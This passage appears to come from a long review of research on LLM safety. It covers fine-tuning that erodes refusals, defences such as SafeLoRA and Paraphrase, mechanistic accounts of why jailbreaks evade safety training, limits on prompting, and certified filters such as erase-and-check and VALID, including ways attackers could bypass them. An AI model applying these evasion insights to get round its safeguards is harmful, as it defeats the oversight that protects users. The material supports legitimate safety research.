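| Running average | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

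Better settings helped all three models, but Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 were still much less safe than LLaMA-2. Even with the running average, between 37% and 71% of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak succeeded, although some of that weakness may predate the fine-tuning.

The choice of dataset also matters. Fine-tuning on a third instruction collection, ORCA, left LLaMA-2's success rate at 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. Open-ended instructions therefore don't always weaken refusals, and maths problems sometimes do.

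Researchers outside the group have also found that settings matter. Qi and colleagues saw more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches, and He and colleagues found the same for batch size. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) recommends a cautious learning rate as a simple precaution. But even a company that followed the instructions could have had the same problem, because Qi and colleagues got their 16.1% with the officially recommended settings for LLaMA-2.

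Other researchers doubt that careful choices can remove the risk. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples severely weakened refusals. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced the attack success rate, in one case from 83% to 54%, but it stayed above 52% in every case. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the loss of safety is systematic and depends on the task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of fundamental limits on how much safety a model can keep as it gains new abilities.

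These results are compatible with the group's if what matters is how far training moves a model from its starting point. Kim and colleagues found that success rates tended to rise with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. But gentle training isn't enough to stop someone who wants to cause damage. Eiras and colleagues used LoRA and a low learning rate throughout, and their reformatted data still produced success rates of up to 84%.

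Results are hard to compare exactly because most teams run each experiment once with fixed settings, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out. Even the effect of longer training is uncertain. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes through the training data than after one, while Lyu and colleagues generally found more harm with more passes.

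### A check on newer models

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from the National Research Council Canada, is the closest independent test of the group's first finding. The researchers used LoRA to train four newer models on tasks with checkable answers. They chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on each task, as a company probably would, and then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model labeled harmful.

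| Model | Before | GSM8K (maths) | Science10k (reasoning) | ARC (multiple choice) | BoolQ (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

In 13 of the 16 cases, the rate fell or rose by less than three points. The two largest increases, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, probably come from errors by the judge. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and often replied to harmful requests the same way, and the judge labeled many of those meaningless replies unsafe. The remaining case is the smallest Llama model trained on BoolQ, where the rate rose by almost eight points.

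These results broadly support the claim that ordinary task data do little damage under LoRA, but the support is weaker for training that stops early. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, and Eiras and colleagues had stopped after one pass. Most models were most accurate after the last of five passes. The results also depended on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

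### Rewritten safety data and its rivals

Several newer defences need no safety examples. SafeLoRA compares a chat model with the version from before its safety training, and uses the difference between their weights to correct the fine-tuned model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA made the Llama models safer but usually less accurate. On Science10k, the safest version lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy by nine points. On Qwen3 8B, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%).

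*AsFT* uses the same difference in weights during training to discourage updates that lead away from safe behaviour. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a way to repair the model after training, which makes harmful answers less likely and is meant to preserve performance on the task.

Kim and colleagues compared their running average with mixing in safety examples. After training on Alpaca, the attack success rate for LLaMA-2 was 18.5% with neither, 9.8% with safety examples and 3.1% with the running average. But the safety examples were unchanged, and Eiras and colleagues had already found such examples much less effective than rewritten ones. The running average also reduced the attack success rate from 45.8% to 0% on a small dataset that Qi and colleagues had designed to make models obey every request. A provider controls the training settings, so it could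 use this method against malicious customers too.

The easiest option may be to leave safety instructions out of the training data and add them only when the model is in use, as Lyu and colleagues propose. For LLaMA-2 trained on GSM8K, this lowered the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 1%, while maths accuracy fell from 33% to 30%. Using the same safety instructions during training as well gave an attack success rate of 18%.

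Lyu and colleagues also found that ordinary safety examples in the style of the test requests brought the success rate of harmful requests close to 0%, but the model still often complied when a harmful request was blended with a maths problem. Paraphrase might prevent some of these failures, since it makes safety examples resemble maths problems, but Eiras and colleagues didn't test blended requests.

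Their evidence for Paraphrase comes mainly from LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023. They also tried it on LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-3.5, using only the PIQA dataset, and harmful instructions succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on both. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues included Paraphrase in their comparisons, so the rates below 1% come only from its inventors, who measured them on models that are now several generations old.

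## What do safety training and prompting change inside a language model?

Even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which suggests that safety training changes only a small part of the model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for that part and found a small change in the weights that affects unsafe requests but has almost no effect on safe ones. They argue that jailbreaks work by avoiding this change. Jain did the work as an intern at Five AI, and Torr was a co-author.

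Petrov, Torr and Bibi studied how much a prompt can change a model's behaviour when the weights stay fixed. They first proved a limit on what any prompt can do inside a model, and then proved that, for some models, a suitable prompt can produce almost any behaviour.

### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is unsafe can depend on the combination of its task and its object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with the same property, so that they knew exactly which requests were unsafe and could compare a model before and after safety training.

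In this language, grammar rules generate strings of 15 to 25 symbols, which stand for the object. Twelve other symbols stand for tasks. Each task replaces every symbol in the string with another, following a fixed table. A request contains two tasks and a string, and the correct answer is the string after both replacements.

The strings come from two branches of the grammar. Safety training used ten of the twelve tasks. Eight of these are safe and two are unsafe for strings from one branch, and the numbers are reversed for strings from the other. A model therefore needs both the task and the string to determine whether to refuse. It refuses by repeatedly outputting the same "null" symbol.

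The models were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with about three million parameters. They first learned the language and how to carry out the tasks. Jain and colleagues then compared three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised training makes the preferred output more likely. That is the correct answer for a safe request and a refusal for an unsafe one.
- Unlearning does the same, and also makes the unwanted output less likely.
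- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both outputs too, but measures how far their probabilities have moved from those of the model before safety training.

All three taught the models to refuse almost every ordinary unsafe request and still answer the safe ones.

### New outputs for unsafe inputs

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Jain and colleagues focused on the MLPs, which multiply a token's activations (its internal numbers) by matrices of weights.

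The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Take this two-by-two matrix, with a semicolon between its rows:

W = [1 1; 0 0], so W turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, 0)

The input (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so the null space consists of (1, −1) and its multiples. The second number in W's output is always zero, so no input gives (0, 1). The left null space of W consists of the directions at right angles to every output W can produce.

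Suppose a safe request has activations (2, 2) and an unsafe one has (3, 1). W turns both into (4, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them. Now suppose safety training adds a second matrix to W:

ΔW = [0 0; 1 −1], so ΔW turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₁ − x₂)

The safe request still gives (4, 0), but the unsafe one now gives (4, 2). The old output of 4 remains, and the 2 is in a direction the old weights never used. Later layers can use the 2 to trigger a refusal.

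This is roughly what Jain and colleagues found in the last two layers of their models. ΔW's outputs lay mostly in the left null space of the old weights, which they summarise less exactly as safety training sending unsafe inputs into the null space. ΔW also had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones.

Some of the alignment with the left null space would occur by chance. The MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights can reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length in the left null space. The stronger evidence is that the weight change lay much less in the left null space when a model was trained further to follow instructions instead of receiving safety training.

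The activations also formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests. Jain and colleagues measured the separation by taking each request's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracting its distance from the average safe one. The result should be positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones. The gap between the groups was widest in the deeper layers, and wider after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. After DPO, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones.

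They also tested whether ΔW causes the refusals, by adding different amounts of it to the old weights:

W(α) = W + α · ΔW

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the model from its state before safety training to its state afterwards, and the clusters separated further as α increased. Raising α above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe requests. This second result is better evidence than the clusters alone, because it shows that changing ΔW changes the model's behaviour.

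### Checks on Llama

To see whether real models work the same way, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 safe and unsafe requests, each with a task and an object, and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 of each kind. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat models, but not in the pretrained version of Llama-2.

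In Llama-2, the difference between the chat and pretrained weights again lay largely in the left null space of the pretrained weights, and the activations had shifted more for unsafe requests than for safe ones.

But Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training and no safety training, so the difference in weights combines the effects of both. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this hindered their analysis. Llama-2's MLP layers also produce more numbers than they take in, so a large part of almost any change would fall in the left null space. The Llama results are consistent with the account, but the evidence that safety training specifically causes the effect comes from the artificial language.

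### Jailbreaks that resemble safe requests

Jain and colleagues imitated three kinds of jailbreak in the artificial language. The first combines a safe task with an unsafe one, and the second mixes safe and unsafe objects. The third uses a task symbol that never appeared in safety training but means the same as one that did, much like translating a harmful request into a language that the safety training left out.

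The table shows, in percent, how closely the outputs matched a refusal on ordinary unsafe requests and how closely they matched the answer the model should have withheld. All three models were trained at the higher of two learning rates.

| Safety training | Refusal, ordinary unsafe request | Answer, ordinary unsafe request | Answer, mixed tasks | Answer, mixed objects | Answer, unfamiliar symbol |
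|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

Mixing objects or using an unfamiliar symbol defeated all three kinds of training almost completely. Jain and colleagues found that the successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe requests, and that ΔW had little effect on these activations. In the two-by-two example, a jailbreak might have activations of (2.1, 1.9). The new weights turn these into (4, 0.2), which is almost the same as the safe output.

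This explains the failures well, though parts of the result are unsurprising. Two of the three jailbreaks contain safe material by design, so their activations should be closer to those of safe requests. And if ΔW causes the refusals, any successful attack must have avoided or overcome its effect. The finding shows that these attacks avoided it rather than overcoming it, which suggests that safety training should cover a wider range of requests.

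Two of the tests come from research on image classifiers. One is a white-box attack that appends vectors to the request and uses gradients to adjust them, under a limit on their norm. As these attacks became stronger, the activations again moved closer to those of safe requests.

The other test measures local Lipschitz sensitivity, which is how quickly the model's top score changes when its input changes slightly:

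sensitivity at x = ‖∇f(x)‖₂

Safety training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe requests and raised it for safe ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that better safety training makes attacks harder to construct. The table supports this for mixed tasks, where DPO and unlearning held up much better than supervised training. But both methods failed more than 96% of the time on the other jailbreaks. Unlike the Lipschitz bounds used in certificates, a small gradient at one point guarantees nothing about inputs further away. Several image defences also had small gradients and still failed against attacks that didn't rely on gradients.

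### One direction, a few tokens or no separate part?

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in 13 open chat models. They found it by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation x:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

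Without this direction the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and with extra amounts of it they refused harmless ones.

This agrees well with the work of Jain and colleagues, who call their own experiments with ΔW similar in spirit. Arditi's team studied how a finished model triggers a refusal, while Jain's team studied how training created the trigger. The number of directions is less certain, since later researchers found several that govern safety. They also found that refusals became less common when prompts avoided the words that activate those directions.

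Xiangyu Qi, who also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning, found with colleagues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer. If an attacker gets a model past the point where it would normally begin a refusal, the model often continues with the harmful answer.

That doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues, who measured the effect of ΔW at the position where the model chooses its first output symbol. Their table may show the same weakness. After supervised training, the scores for refusing and answering ordinary unsafe requests add to 151%, so they can't describe the same outputs. The team may have scored each symbol with the correct earlier symbols already in place. If so, the model almost always continued a refusal once one had begun, but it also continued a harmful answer about half the time.

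*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a set of directions in the weights or activations that governs only safety, and found none. The directions that mattered for safe behaviour also mattered for other behaviour, including harmful answers. The paper also cites earlier studies in which freezing the weights most closely linked to safety didn't keep a model safe during fine-tuning.

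This conflicts with the idea that safety training adds a separate component that developers could find and protect. It doesn't contradict the measurements in the artificial language, where the tasks are simple and the two models differ only in safety training. A direction can also control refusal, as in the experiments by Arditi's team, and still affect other things. The evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues is more relevant than the Llama checks to whether safety can be separated from everything else in real models, because the Llama checks never isolated safety training.

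### What a prefix cannot change

Typed prompts and soft prompts both go in front of the user's input at a model's first layer. Prefix-tuning adds vectors in front of the input at every attention layer. A prefix can do anything a typed prompt can, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved such a limit. In an attention layer, each token i gives every token j a score s, and the layer converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

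Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

Suppose a token divides its attention among three others in the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix adds one more term to the softmax denominator. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the other shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, but their ratio is still 6:3:1. No prefix can make the token attend more to the second of the three than to the first in that layer.

The effect on the layer's output is just as simple. If the original output is t and the prefix takes a share α of the attention, the new output is

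t′ = α · v + (1 − α) · t

where v is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix pulls the output towards v, and the user's input affects only how strong the pull is. A longer prefix offers more directions to pull in, though Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of them. Full fine-tuning can change the scores themselves and therefore the whole pattern of attention.

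In one test, a small transformer with one layer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got 91% of the sequences right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached 0% on the same task, because the model's attention stayed mostly on the smallest digits.

Another one-layer model had learned four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Without a prefix, it performed one of them at random. A prefix made it perform the right task 90% to 98% of the time. With a prefix, a 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy at sorting the numbers and then adding one, a combination it had never done in training. But it reached only 1% at replacing each number with how many times it appears. A prefix can therefore select or combine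 abilities the model already has, but it is poor at adding new ones.

The one-layer sorting result follows almost directly from the theorem. In deeper models, a prefix can change the attention pattern of later layers by changing their inputs. Petrov and colleagues showed, for a simplified two-layer model, that this indirect effect is more limited than fine-tuning. They didn't prove a general limit for deep models, where their evidence is experimental. On the counting task, a four-layer model reached 92% accuracy with LoRA and 0% with a prefix containing the same number of trainable values.

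### How a prefix can still specify any function

Petrov then tried to prove a stronger limit. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), he describes looking for two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts. He found none and eventually proved the opposite.

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy if it gets the right prefix. A single attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, is enough for a function of one input.

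The prefix works like a table of examples. Each entry stores an input aₖ and the value f(aₖ) that the function should have there. When a new input x arrives, the head compares it with the stored inputs and takes a weighted average of their values:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ exp(λ x·aₖ) f(aₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ x·aₖ)

All the inputs lie on a sphere, so a larger dot product x·aₖ means that the two points are closer. The number λ controls how strongly the head favours the nearest entries. On a circle, for instance, suppose one stored point is 10 degrees from x and another is 80 degrees away. With λ = 10, the nearer point gets about 3,300 times as much weight, so the output is almost exactly the value stored there. More stored points and a larger λ give a closer approximation. (The theorem itself needs a sphere with at least eight dimensions.)

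To compute a function of a whole sequence, fixed layers first compress the sequence into a single number, and later heads use that number to look up each output. This takes two attention layers plus one for each position in the sequence, or three layers in total if the last has many heads.

The two theorems are consistent because the table doesn't require any change in how the user's tokens attend to one another. Those tokens attend to the prefix instead, and the single head is designed to ignore all other content. For sequences, the fixed weights combine the tokens in the same way for every function, and the prefix supplies the part that depends on the function.

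The theorems also cover different models. The limit on relative attention holds in any transformer of the standard design, but the second result requires only that some suitable transformer exists, so it doesn't apply to every model. For example, if one of a model's MLPs turns every input into zero, no prefix can recover the lost information.

The construction is also extremely inefficient. Petrov and colleagues proved an upper bound on the prefix length needed for an error of at most ε, on a sphere of dimension m:

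N = O(ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²))

With m = 8, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. The usual estimate for training a network's weights grows as ε^−m, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. Petrov and colleagues point out that their bound may be far from the best possible, so real prefixes may not need to be nearly that long.

### Later theorems

Later work showed that the special weights in the Oxford construction are not essential. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given the right soft prompt. Their method involves a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the layer.

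*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces the upper bound on the number of prompt tokens by replacing one of the model's activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside its MLPs. Petrov's thesis extends universal approximation to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and have no attention layers.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) goes beyond continuous functions and proves that a single transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right prompt. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) still lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as an unexplored question, though the proof above answers at least part of it.

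Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied the limits of prompting in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained model as a predictor that has learned which tasks are common in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about which of those tasks it has been given. For some target tasks, no prompt can make such a predictor optimal, and only changing the weights will help. This supports the earlier Oxford finding that prompts mostly draw on existing abilities, using an argument that doesn't depend on attention.

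*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the Oxford explanation for why prefix-tuning sometimes performs badly. In its experiments, prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of language models, and longer prefixes changed them more, but performance was still poor. This suggests that fixed attention patterns aren't the main reason for poor results in large models. It doesn't refute the theorem, which allows a prefix to take attention away from the content and to change the patterns in later layers.

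### Can a prompt give a model new behaviour?

The two Oxford theorems seem to have opposite implications for safety. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues wrote that prompting "cannot steer the model towards new adversarial behaviors". If so, successful jailbreaks must use abilities the model already had, so safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Jain and colleagues' results fit this view, since ΔW adds a refusal signal and leaves most of the old computation in place.

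The universal approximation theorem weakens the claim about new behaviour. If a prompt can specify any function, it could in principle specify a harmful one that the model never learned. Petrov and colleagues are concerned that this may be impossible to prevent, but add that their proof requires unusual weights, so the risk may not apply to real models. In his thesis, Petrov softened the earlier claim from "cannot" to "might be unable".

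For ordinary jailbreaks, hidden abilities are the more useful explanation. A prompt that works as a table of answers would have to contain the harmful information, so the attacker would learn little from the model. A short jailbreak that produces detailed instructions must get most of them from what the model learned in training. Similarly, when a developer uses a prompt to make a model refuse, the prompt may change which behaviour the model selects, but the harmful ability is still in the weights.

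In large models, selecting an old ability is hard to distinguish from learning a new one. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues predicted that prompting would fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many example translations. Petrov's thesis describes a later test with Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. Large commercial models came close to human performance when their prompts included parts of the book. Further research found that the models had learned mainly from the book's example translations and made little use of its explanations of grammar.

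## Can anything be guaranteed about a language model's output?

Most of the certificates for image classifiers cover every picture within a short distance of the original. That is useful because a tiny change to every pixel doesn't change what a picture shows.

The smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces one token, and adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. Two requests for the same harmful thing may also have no words in common. Counting edits therefore can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

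A language model's output is also harder to certify than an image classifier's. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a certificate can guarantee that the answer stays "cat". A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and nobody can list all the harmful ones. Researchers have therefore certified narrower properties than overall safety.

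### Erasing the end of a prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, studied attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt.

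The guarantee holds because if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. So if the filter flags P by itself, erase-and-check blocks P with any ending of up to d tokens. The share of harmful requests covered by the guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which researchers can measure without running any attacks.

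With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The method let through 94% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens. A small classifier that the team fine-tuned partly on AdvBench requests raised these figures to 100% and 98%.

The filter needs 21 checks to cover added endings of up to 20 tokens. If the attacker can insert one block of up to d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows as n × d, or about 2,000 for a 20-token block in a 100-token prompt. With k such blocks it grows as (nd)ᵏ, and with up to d scattered tokens it grows as nᵈ. Even three scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt would require 166,751 checks. More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a safe prompt by mistake.

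The guarantee also assumes that removing the extra tokens leaves the harmful request intact. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested the method on attacks that spread the harmful intent through the whole prompt, for example by giving the model a persona. Erasing up to half the prompt made no difference.

SmoothLLM is closer to randomized smoothing. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority result. Its original certificate holds only if changing a certain number of characters always disables an adversarial suffix. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for exceptions with a stated probability, which is more believable, but researchers have to estimate that probability from known attacks.

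### A small model that knows one subject

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), including Torr, Bibi and Ghanem, consider a chatbot with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. They limit the probability that it writes a given off-topic text, whatever the prompt, and do so without measuring distances between prompts.

They call the texts that suit the job the target domain. Outside it is a forbidden set F, which might include advice on tax fraud, and harmless material such as meaningless strings of words. A model has an "atomic certificate" for a text y if

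P(the model writes y, given prompt x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

It has a "domain certificate" at level ε if ε_y is at most ε for every text in F.

An ordinary chatbot has no useful certificate, because asking it to repeat a text can make that text almost certain to appear. Emde and colleagues therefore add a much smaller "guide" model, trained from scratch only on text from the target domain. The guide only assigns a probability to the finished response, without receiving the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to change the probability it gives a particular text.

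Their algorithm, VALID, has four steps:

1. The large model L writes a complete response y, N tokens long, to the prompt x.
2. VALID returns the response if log₂[ L(y|x) / G(y) ] ≤ kN, where G(y) is the guide's probability for it.
3. If the response fails this test, L writes another, up to T attempts in total.
4. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer.

The constant k limits how much more likely the response may be under the large model than under the guide. With k = 2, the limit is a factor of 2² = 4 per token on average. The threshold grows with N because the difference between the two models' probabilities adds up over a long response, even a good one.

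### Deriving the bound

Take any text y. If it fails the test for prompt x, the system never returns it, so its probability is zero. If it passes, rearranging the test gives

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The large model writes y with probability L(y|x) on each attempt, and the system reaches that attempt with probability at most 1. Adding up the T attempts gives a bound for the complete system M:

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

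The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt. (The logarithm in the test has to be base 2. With natural logarithms, the factor would be e^(kN).)

This example applies per-token probabilities from an illustration by Emde and colleagues to two ten-token responses, one on-topic and one off-topic. The large model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. With k = 2 and T = 1, the threshold is 20.

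| Response | L's probability | Guide's probability | log₂ of the ratio | Result | Bound for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 | Accepted | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Off topic | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 33 | Rejected | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Off topic, prompt says to repeat it | About 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 66 | Rejected | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

In the last row, the attacker has made the large model almost certain to write the off-topic text, which makes the text fail by a wider margin. To get the text accepted, the attacker would need a prompt that lowers the model's probability of writing it to 10⁻¹⁴ or less.

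Each extra token multiplies the bound by 2ᵏ times the guide's probability for that token. For the off-topic text, with k = 2, this factor is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the bound for a similar text of 100 tokens would be about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. With k = 7, the factor would be 1.28, so the bound would grow with length and guarantee nothing.

### How tight were the bounds?

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

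| Target domain | Large model | Guide | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other collections |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion | 109 million | Other news topics and the collections above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion | 184 million | General questions and answers from SQuAD |

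They first applied the test to existing texts and set k so that VALID refused 10% of the on-topic ones. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular long text is unlikely, so it is more informative to compare the bound with the large model's own probability for the same text. In the medical domain, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability the large model gave the text after its ordinary prompt. The medical test was somewhat easier than real use, because the team had removed off-topic answers that could also have been medical ones and focused on answers of at least ten tokens.

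With k = 5.35, VALID rejected 99% of the off-topic medical texts and only 1% of the on-topic ones. It did worse on responses that the large model wrote, which are what it would judge in practice. With one attempt, VALID accepts a response exactly when the bound is at least as high as the large model's probability for it, so the rate at which off-topic responses passed can be worked out from the published figures. At a threshold that refused 1% of good answers, more than half of the off-topic responses passed. At least a tenth still passed when the threshold refused 10% of good answers, and fewer than a tenth passed when it refused 20%. The bound holds for each of these texts, but that doesn't ensure that the system usually stays on topic.

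Emde and colleagues first chose the guarantee for a domain certificate, then measured the refusals of on-topic answers. Certifying every off-topic text in the medical test set at 10⁻⁵ meant refusing 15% of on-topic answers. They also used two medical benchmarks, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and counted a question as correct only if the large model chose the right option and VALID accepted the benchmark's own written answer.

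| Certified limit for each listed off-topic text | PubMedQA score (%) | Medical MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | – | 37.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7 | – |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7 | 14.1 |

Without VALID, the large model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, so the certificate at 10⁻⁵ lowered the score by 6.7 points. The MMLU results are much worse, and they replace incorrect figures in an earlier version of the study. Emde and colleagues attribute them to the guide's training data, which came from PubMedQA. Many MMLU answers are medical but differ from that data, so VALID rejects them. Emde and colleagues expect training the guide on questions like MMLU's to help, but they haven't tested this.

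Allowing five attempts roughly halved the refusals of on-topic answers and raised the bound only fivefold. If every question had the same 15% chance of refusal on each attempt, five attempts would have almost eliminated refusals, so some on-topic questions are probably refused repeatedly.

The large model is useful because it can do the task better than a model trained only on medical text, though both would stay on topic. In a test on an artificial sorting task, a small model trained only on the target domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model. The guide can be bad at the task as long as it can recognise the right kind of text.

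### What the bound leaves out

The domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response per year from a list of forbidden texts. They recommend certifying it at about 10⁻⁹, which is roughly right for one text because the service handles about 315 million requests a year. But if the list has 1,000 texts, the bounds could add up to one in a million, which would allow a forbidden response about every 28 hours.

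The problem is much worse for meanings, because people can express the same advice in many ways. If a piece of tax-fraud advice has 40 places where either of two words would do, it has about 10¹² versions. Bounding the probability of each version at 10⁻¹⁰ puts no limit on their total probability, because the bounds add up to about 100.

Emde and colleagues considered adding up the bounds over the whole forbidden set, but decided against it because the set is too large to go through and too hard to define. They can instead estimate the bound for the worst single text from a sample. But a sample can easily miss the worst text, so the domain certificate covers only the sampled texts. Anyone can calculate the bound for a new text, but it may be higher than the certified level.

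The total would not be useful for long responses even if the forbidden set were perfectly defined. For forbidden texts of length N, the bounds add up to T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide would write any of them. With k = 2, N = 100 and one attempt, keeping the total below one in a million would require that probability to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which no test could confirm. A threshold that didn't grow with length would remove the exponential growth, but the system would then reject many good long answers.

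VALID also can't stop harmful answers that belong to the domain. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is still writing medical text, and the guide may not distinguish that sentence from one giving the correct dose. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID is probably incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it". The guide also makes mistakes because it isn't given the prompt. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file taxes, but not to how often to shower. To reduce such mistakes, they suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

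They also discuss an attacker who makes the large model begin its answer with a string to which the guide assigns an unusually high probability, followed by forbidden content. They reply that the attacker can see only whether the system answers, not the guide's weights or probabilities. They add that the guide was not trained on the forbidden content, so it should give the rest of the answer a very low probability. The mathematical bound would still hold for the combined text, but it could be higher than for the forbidden content alone, and the list may not include the combined text.

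### Bounding the total for one prompt

Other researchers have bounded the total probability of a bad response, but usually for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a rule. It can then classify the prompt as safe or risky, or leave it undecided if the bounds are too far apart.

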